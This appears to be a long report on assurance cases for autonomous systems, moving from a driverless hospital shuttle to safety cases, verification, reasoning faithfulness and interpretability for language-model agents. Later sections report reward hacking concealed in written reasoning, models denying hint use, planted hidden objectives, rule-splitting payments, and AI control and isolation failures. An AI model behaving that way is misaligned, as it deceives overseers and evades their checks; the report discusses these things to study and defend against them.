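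For the second sub-claim, 3,000 crossings without a miss give 95% confidence that the sensors miss fewer than about 1 person in 1,000 in conditions like those of the trials. But suppose the engineers ran all the trials between May and August. In December, the sun is low behind the crossing at half past three, when the day shift goes home. The cameras may still detect people reliably in that light, but the trials give no reason to believe that they do.

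Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. They could answer this one by repeating the trials in December, by adding radar, which low sun can't dazzle, or by not running the shuttle at those times and narrowing the top claim to match. Otherwise, they should record the doubt as a remaining risk, and the regulator can refuse the permit because of it.

The argument can also be incomplete even when all the evidence is good. For example, a shuttle that brakes hard for a pigeon may throw a standing passenger to the floor. The first three sub-claims don't cover people inside the shuttle, so the case depends on whether the attendant happened to see somebody fall.

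In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) built an assurance case with 506 nodes for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. One claim is that a large graphite block can safely absorb a beam. The defeater, or reason to doubt the claim, is that the block might overheat. Part of the answer is a procedure that prevents an experiment from starting while the block is too hot.

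### Guidance for learned components and whole vehicles

The shuttle's second sub-claim is the hardest to support because it concerns a trained network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer ready-made patterns for such arguments and a process for producing the evidence. The process, developed at the University of York, has six stages:

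1. define what the network does in the larger system;
2. turn the system's safety needs into requirements for the network, such as how many people it must detect at 12 m;
3. show that the data are suitable (for a hospital, they should include people on crutches and in wheelchairs);
4. train the network and justify the choices made along the way;
5. verify it on data that the developers did not use for training;
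6. check that it still works once it is part of the vehicle.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is for networks that engineers train on labelled data before release, so it wouldn't cover a shuttle that kept learning from its journeys. Its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. An explanation can support the safety argument but isn't required.

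UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle. A company that follows it writes a safety case and has independent assessors examine it. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the safety case has to address, but it doesn't set a minimum mileage or a maximum crash rate. The lists should help with gaps like the falling passenger, provided the people who wrote them thought of such cases.

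UL 4600 also requires companies to keep measuring whether the claims in the case remain true. The shuttle's operator could count how often the radar detects a person whom the camera missed. If that number rises in December, the second sub-claim may no longer be true, and the operator finds out before the shuttle hits anyone.

### Layers around the network

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that evidence about a network can ever justify very high confidence in it. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. An airliner's critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take some 115,000 years. Aircraft meet this standard because engineers understand their design almost completely and can argue that it contains few or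 no faults, whereas nobody understands a trained network that well.

They therefore recommend relying on the network as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems. They call this the dependability perspective, and contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective that tries to assure the network itself. On the shuttle, one layer could be a monitor with a simple verified controller, like the one for following distance. A bumper switch could cut the power on contact, and the 20 km/h limit would make any collision less severe.

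A layer that relies on the network's perception shares its errors. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs AI to perceive the road, so no design avoids this problem completely. They suggest, among other things, using guards that work in different ways and defining the operating conditions very narrowly. For example, a shuttle on one short road is a much easier case than a taxi in San Francisco.

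### How prior confidence reduces the miles needed

The RAND calculation of 275 million miles without a death assumes no prior knowledge of the car, but a company that has verified a good guard has some. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take such knowledge into account.

Assessors first state how confident they are, before any road testing, that the car meets an ambitious target. They don't have to say how likely every other death rate is. The method fills the gap with the worst possibility that fits their statement. If the car meets the target, it only just does so. If it misses, its death rate is only just above the limit that the test is meant to rule out, because that kind of bad car is the hardest to expose by driving. When nobody has died, the number of miles needed is:

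> n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

Here θ is the assessors' confidence beforehand, ε is the target, p is the limit and c is the confidence they want at the end. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε at a hundredth of that and c at 95%. They give the first and fourth results below, and the others follow from the formula:

| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to show that it is no worse than they are |
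|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Assessors who are 50% confident that the car is a hundred times as safe as human drivers need almost as many miles as RAND's figure, while those who are 80% confident need just over half as many. The hundredfold target matters less than one might expect, since the formula gives 137 million miles for assessors who are 90% confident that the car is only twice as safe as human drivers.

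The last row shows a danger of relying on prior confidence, since assessors who start out 95% confident don't need to test at all. Zhao and colleagues want the starting figure to be the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults. Driverless cars have few predecessors, so an assessor would have to guess, and a company would want that guess to be high.

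A single death more than cancels the saving. With the same assumptions and 90% confidence beforehand, the car would then need about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the calculation without prior knowledge. This is because the worst possibility changes. A car that meets the target might be almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is one of the bad ones. (The figure assumes that no car can do better than one death in a quadrillion miles.)

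The method can also handle software updates. Suppose a fleet has driven 69 million miles without a death before the company installs a new version. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, or roughly ten weeks of driving for Waymo's fleet in late 2025. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), however, accepts only tests of the same version as evidence.

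The same reasoning applies when a car moves to a new city. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free test scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one. This is a sensible compromise between counting the old record in full and discarding it, but somebody still has to judge how similar the two settings are.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the method to justify introducing a system gradually. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for some time without failing, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long without failing. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could justify a first year with 100,000 hours of service, and a failure-free first year could justify a larger fleet. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, objects that the first passengers face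 a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the risk is tolerable from the start. Their reply depends on the initial 95% confidence, which they say has to come mostly from the guards.

### What regulators ask for

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two instruments, a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

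The other instrument is a technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it as requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said both instruments rely more on these measures than on strict tests with a pass mark.

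This flexibility makes sense, because no fixed test could cover every kind of vehicle and road. But much then depends on how well the authorities can assess a safety case. In October, the US regulator NHTSA submitted a list, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, of possible topics for guidance on the rules. It includes work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance, all of which have caused problems for Waymo.

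The EU's AI Act applies less to cars than people often assume. Article 13 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

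The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. The European Commission must take Articles 13 and 15 into account when it writes new rules for vehicles, but the articles don't bind carmakers directly.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes the European aviation regulator's first usable guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a human. The regulator extended the guidance in 2024 to systems that work with a human as a team. Neither version covers aircraft that fly without human oversight.

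The engineering body IEEE has two relevant voluntary standards. IEEE 7009 covers the design of systems that fail safely, as the shuttle does when it stops and calls an operator. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a system at level 3 can explain on request what it has just done, and one at level 4 can also answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

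### Explanations for users and records for investigators

IEEE 7001 separates these groups because they need different information. A passenger on a stopped shuttle needs to know within seconds whether to stay in her seat, and one plain sentence is enough. An investigator has months and needs the sensor data, the software version, the commands to the brakes and any messages from the remote operator. The sentence the software generated for the passenger is a poor substitute for these records because it may not give the real reason the shuttle stopped.

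The rules partly separate record-keeping from explanation. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, while the transparency duties are in Article 13. The draft UN rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data about the driving system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The AI Act's right to an explanation is for people affected by decisions such as a loan refusal, and the stored data would be more useful to a cyclist hit by an automated car.

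Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating logging as a critical function, even though logging doesn't itself prevent accidents. Their example is the Horizon accounting system of the British Post Office. Courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices because Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. The software was faulty, but the accused found this very hard to prove. They needed records they could inspect and an organisation willing to hand them over, rather than an explanation from the software.

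### Paper safety

A British military accident is the best-known evidence that paperwork can get in the way of safety. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had not dealt with this danger.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the fatal one. He described the result as a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real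 safety.

This clearly supports the claim that a safety case can give false assurance. The evidence that the safety case displaced other safety work is weaker. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. That isn't much for a fleet of military aircraft, and we don't know what else the ministry would have done with the money. The safety case probably displaced attention instead, because people who believed that somebody had checked the aircraft had less reason to look again.

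According to the quoted passages, one reason the work was so poor was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The accident is therefore at least as much of a problem for those who would rely on operating records instead of paperwork, since the long record made people stop looking for a danger that had been there the whole time.

Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

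Haddon-Cave found that auditors of safety cases checked whether people had followed the process rather than whether the argument was any good. A witness at an earlier rail inquiry had made the same complaint. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that a company can use an AI audit to make a bad system look respectable if nobody specifies who does the audit, against what standard and with what access.

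An audit rule can also produce very few audits. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit results from only 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect

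Nobody seems to have measured whether assurance cases reduce accidents, or whether they take money and time from safety work that would do more good. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for their value "poor" and say they think the money for a safety case probably comes out of other safety work. Their view carries some weight because they work at York, where much of the method comes from, and Hawkins is the first author of AMLAS. But their claim about money rests on an argument about how budgets work, and they give no figures.

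The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson makes the stronger claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gives no source for this and that the published North Sea data don't support it. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore rules, so he isn't neutral. He agrees with her that there are few rigorous studies. Comparing accident rates wouldn't settle the matter anyway, since dangerous industries are more likely to have to write safety cases.

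Viger and colleagues' study of the Large Hadron Collider is a rare attempt to measure the effort and benefit of an assurance case. The case took 91.9 days of work, for a protection system that cost roughly $200 million. Viger and colleagues found doubts that did not appear in the documents they had used. CERN's experts confirmed all of these doubts and added only a handful more.

That is a good result for finding doubts, but the study didn't measure whether the collider became any safer. The documents were public, so CERN's engineers may already have known about some of the doubts. Three of the four people who built the case work for a company that specialises in assurance cases. Building the case took little effort, but it could still have displaced other safety work, so it should be compared with what else those engineers could have done for safety in 92 days.

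Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still lists confirmation bias, safety cases written after the fact and paperwork exercises as weaknesses of current practice. He proposes that engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe, as they do with defeaters. This is plausible and takes little effort, but it hasn't been tested against accidents either.

### What holding a company to account requires

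Those who want accountability instead of verification and explanation have to say how a court would decide a case. Suppose the shuttle hits a nurse in the glare of a December afternoon, and she sues the company that built it. She has to show what the shuttle should have done, which requires some kind of specification; what it did, which requires logs; and that the difference caused her injury, which may require engineers to repeat the scene with and without the glare. Bryson's proposal to hold companies liable unless they can show diligence requires much the same evidence.

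The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it easier for someone injured by an autonomous system to claim compensation. It treats software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so clear rules help victims as well as engineers.

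Compensating victims can require much less evidence than establishing who was responsible. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured car causes an accident on a road while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has to establish only that the car was driving itself and caused the accident. A log can show whether the car or a person was driving, and the victim doesn't have to find a fault in the software or explain its behaviour. The insurer needs fuller evidence to recover the money from the manufacturer, as does a regulator deciding whether similar vehicles should stop running.

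The assurance case can become evidence against the company. If the engineers recorded the December sun as a remaining risk, the nurse's lawyer can show that the company knew about it and ran the shuttle anyway. This is the kind of accountability critics ask for, but it also gives companies a reason not to write down their doubts. A regulator could counter this by treating the omission of an obvious doubt as worse than recording and accepting it.

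## Agents built on language models

The hospital shuttle's assurance case is manageable because the shuttle does one job on one short road. An agent built on a language model may have to do almost anything a person can do at a computer. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans a series of steps and carries them out by writing code, browsing websites, sending messages or running other programs. For example, the owner of a small building firm might ask an agent that handles the firm's email, files and payments to chase unpaid invoices one day and to find out why the firm's website is slow the next.

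Nobody can write down an operational design domain for such an agent. A carmaker can restrict a car to dry roads below 50 km/h, but the agent has to read whatever email a stranger sends, and the email may contain instructions. The agent's operating record is also hard to interpret, because its work has no standard unit comparable to a mile driven. If it chases 10,000 invoices without trouble, the owner still learns little about what it will do to the website. Verifiers also cannot prove much about the network itself, since they already struggle with some networks of fewer than 80,000 parameters and large language models have billions.

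These agents have one apparent advantage over a self-driving car. Many of them write out their reasoning before they act, so the owner can read, for example, why an agent is about to pay a supplier. This helps her only if the written reason is the agent's actual reason.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to get guarantees about powerful AI systems despite these difficulties. They think testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They want every high-risk system to come with a quantitative guarantee, which they would build from three parts:

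- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model is a much more detailed version of φ, the assumptions about the environment in Russell and colleagues' verification theorem.

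For the building firm, the specification might be that no more than £500 leaves its account in a day without the owner's approval. The world model would describe how the bank processes payments and how the owner approves them. The language model could propose any payment, but a small program called a gatekeeper would block any without a valid proof. Like the monitor that hands a car over to a simpler controller, the gatekeeper works however large or hard to understand the language model is.

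Dalrymple and colleagues rank the versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | People judge the system by intuition | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of what people want in every context |
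| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves a plan safe for n steps, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for a plan of 100 steps but 37% for one of 10,000 steps. So an agent that works for days would need either an extremely accurate model or frequent new proofs.

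Specifications are harder to write for more open-ended tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. They could also replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but an agent that strongly optimizes for fewer complaints might hide the complaints form.

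### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues, much as James Fetzer did, that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. His example is the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out errors in its design, but the proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

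Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need data that nobody can collect, since a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. He expects AI to help with proofs, but not soon enough with models and specifications, where he sees most of the difficulty. He also asks how a user could know that a proof applies to the chatbot she is using online.

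Some of this overstates what the proposal requires. Martinez Suñe points out that Dalrymple and colleagues don't rely on a failure rate of zero, only one that can be quantified. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as its errors are on the side of caution. An engineer may be able to prove that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees without being able to predict the temperature. But a cautious model also rules out harmless things. Ammann's suggestion for screening synthetic DNA, for example, would exclude some useful gene therapies. To match a proof to a machine, she proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware.

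Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, suggests an easier specification for machines that make DNA, requiring them to produce only sequences on an approved list. A biosafety board decides what goes on the list, so the specification doesn't require simulating a human body. The machine's proof is then only as good as the board's judgement, although the board can at least examine the list.

Ammann also concedes that the approach seems unpromising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for areas that are scientifically well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains. In the building firm, the guarantee would cover the agent's payments but not its emails, so an agent that never overpays could still promise a customer something the firm can't deliver.

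Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who argues against the approach in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other AI safety work. A commenter on Ammann's reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds himself, complains that advocates defend the plan's feasibility by discussing narrow, well-understood systems and its importance by discussing powerful general ones. The commenter also calls the plan "vaporware", which another commenter found unfair to a proposal less than a year old. But the complaint about feasibility and importance is sound, and Ammann's concession about chatbots partly confirms it.

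The largest attempt to carry out the plan, Safeguarded AI, has since narrowed. Dalrymple started the programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. ARIA had intended to fund a team to train specialised AI for the work. It dropped this idea, according to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the same abilities anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

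In May 2026, Ammann's new plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, reported that £18 million had moved from training AI to building tools for modelling and proof. She now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. The new focus is close to the verified software that Hatfield-Dodds said he would welcome. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has taken over as director and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The programme ends in 2027.

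### When AI writes the proofs

Verified software has been rare mainly because people had to write the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the effort behind two famous examples. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

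Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to remove this obstacle and make formal verification mainstream. Writing proofs suits AI unusually well because a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, accepts or rejects the result. If the checker is sound, an accepted proof is valid even if a language model that often makes mistakes wrote it, and the model can try again when a proof is rejected.

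By 2026 ordinary coding agents could do much of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent built for everyday programming, got better results than earlier systems designed for proofs when it was given whole lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof. Progress is uneven, though. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* reports a gap of 75% or more between how often models' code passes tests and how often it passes proofs, for models up to April 2026. Proving a lemma that an expert has already stated may be much easier than writing a program and proving it correct.

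Even if proofs become very easy to produce, somebody has to decide what to prove. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this gap, but few would notice every gap in a specification for a company's accounting software.

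de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives an example that shows both the benefit and the limit. An AI rewrites a library for encrypted connections, and the new code passes every test. But the code contains a subtle branch that depends on the secret key, so its running time could reveal something about the key. A proof would expose the fault because the specification requires the running time not to depend on the key. If nobody had thought of timing, the faulty code could have come with a valid proof.

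*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that the usual tools verify programs but offer little help in validating the specifications. AI could write the specifications too, but *LiveFMBench* (2026) reports that models and agents still fail to produce correct ones, even under favourable conditions.

*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) is more encouraging. Its software extracts requirements from ordinary text, removes those that the available model of the system can't verify, and translates the rest into formal queries. It worked well in three scenarios involving physical systems, but that is a small sample, and the requirements it removes are the hardest to formalise and may include the most important ones.

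In the programme's new plan, Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce at scale, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. If a firm's rule is that no single payment may exceed £500 without approval, the agent can obey it and still pay a supplier £900 in two halves. This is still an improvement, because the owner has a fair chance of spotting the loophole in one line of plain rules and almost none of spotting it in thousands of lines of code.

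The checker also needs scrutiny if the author of a proof might be trying to cheat. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that today's proof assistants offer too little protection against cheating, and warns that the program described in the proof may differ from the one that runs. A reader's comment mentions a newer checker for the proof assistant Lean, designed to withstand dishonest proofs. The same issue arose with the altered digit-reading networks.

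### Whether written reasons are the real ones

Nobody has a formal specification for a tactful email to an angry customer, so the owner may want to read the agent's reasoning before it sends one. Researchers test whether such reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
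3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases admits that the hint played a part.

Some switches happen by chance, so the count needs a correction. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions with four options each. When they add a hint, the model switches to the hinted answer 300 times and to one of the two other options 40 times. This suggests about 20 chance switches per option, so the hint probably caused about 280 of the 300. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 70 cases, the score is 70/280, or 25%.

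Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint. In one, the question came with a message saying that someone had gained unauthorised access to a system and found the answer there.

| Model | Reasoning mentioned the hint, average of all kinds | Reasoning mentioned the hint about unauthorised access |
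|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. Someone relying on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

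Both models are now old, and newer ones often score better. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with public parameters and found admission rates from about 40% to about 90%. Part of the spread may come from the measurement. In a companion paper, Young applied three ways of recognising an admission to the same reasoning texts. The overall rate ranged from about 70% to about 83% depending on the method, and some models changed places in the ranking. Any comparison between the 25% reported in 2025 and another team's figure is therefore rough at best.

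Even when a model mentions the hint, its account can be misleading. William Walden found in 2026 that models that acknowledged a hint often denied intending to use it, even when the experiment showed that it had changed their answers. As with the driving model and the cyclist, researchers should compare the model's answers with and without the hint, whatever its reasoning contains.

The hint test may understate how useful written reasoning is for catching harmful plans. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it needn't write the hint down. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test in 2025 with hints that took several steps to use, the models nearly always wrote those steps out. If a harmful plan is too complicated for an agent to carry out without working through it in writing, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good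 chance of catching it. A misleading sentence in the owner's email would be harder to catch, because an agent can write one without an elaborate plan.

This argument depends on how a particular model uses its written reasoning, so a good result for one model can't be assumed to hold for the next. Written reasoning became less dependable for monitoring in OpenAI's newest model. Companies that rely on such monitoring therefore need to repeat the tests with every release.

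### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model instead of what it writes. Saliency maps and Shapley values relate an output to its inputs, but interpretability researchers try to find out what the network represents and computes in between. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity of a layer into thousands of "features", some of which people can recognise, such as one that is active when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can then turn a feature up or down and see whether the model's output changes.

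Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, before companies deploy very capable systems that nobody understands.

An experiment at Anthropic supports him up to a point. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only question it from outside. But access to the training data was itself a large advantage, so the result doesn't establish how much access to the internals helped.

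Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has become less ambitious about interpretability. He argued in 2025 that it won't reliably detect deception by itself, because researchers can't show that they have found everything relevant in a network. He still considers it worth having as one safeguard among several. His team had compared sparse autoencoders with probes, which are simple formulas trained to recognise one thing from a network's internal activity. The probes were better at detecting harmful requests, although they require far less computation and explain much less.

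Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more critical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced little of practical use, as should be expected with complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and a model with billions of parameters may likewise have no summary that is both accurate and short enough to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying and learning to control large-scale patterns of activity inside networks.

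Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about summaries is strong against anyone who hopes to understand a whole model, but weaker against an auditor with one question, such as whether the firm's agent treats an email from a stranger as an order from the owner. She doesn't need a complete account of the network to answer that, just as the engineer didn't need one to discover the hedge. Hendrycks and Hiscott also don't entirely reject looking inside networks, so their position is closer to Nanda's than their title suggests.

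AuditBench, a larger test from 2026, supports the modest view. Researchers trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secretly favouring one country, and not to admit them when asked. An AI investigator then tried to uncover the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model in many different ways. Some tools that worked well on their own hardly improved the investigation.

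Researchers deliberately planted the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, and behaviours that arise by accident in training may be easier or harder to find. A skilled person might also use the tools better than an AI investigator did. Still, AuditBench measures what an auditor cares about, which is whether a tool helps her find the problem, and a convincing picture of a feature can't replace that measurement.

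### Safety cases for frontier models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Like the shuttle's safety case, these have to cover a stated use, but the use of a general-purpose agent is difficult to state. Somebody could describe the context of the firm's agent, but the company that trained the underlying model has to consider everyone who might use it.

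Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such a case could rest on several arguments. The simplest is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. When that stops being true, a developer can argue that controls such as isolation and monitoring would stop the model, or that it would behave well even without them. The last argument needs evidence about the model's aims. The hint tests and AuditBench suggest that neither written reasoning nor interpretability can yet provide strong evidence of this, so the case relies heavily on the controls.

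Controls can fail before a model's release. In July 2026, an environment that OpenAI had assumed was isolated turned out not to be. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company responded by tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and temporarily pausing its largest planned training run.

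In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training. This is a sensible extension of the usual practice, because a safety case written only for deployment would come too late for a model that can do damage during training or testing. A case for training is also narrower in scope, since the developer knows which computers the model runs on and who can access them, and can describe these conditions far better than the public's use of the finished model.

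The safety case might include the claim that the model can't reach any outside system during training. Good evidence for this would come from independent experts who tried to break the isolation, repeated their attempts whenever the equipment changed, and tested whether an alarm would stop the run if they succeeded. A network diagram would be poor evidence because it shows only what the designers intended. The safety case should also cover what happens if the monitor misses something, because a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may work less well on the new model than on the previous one.
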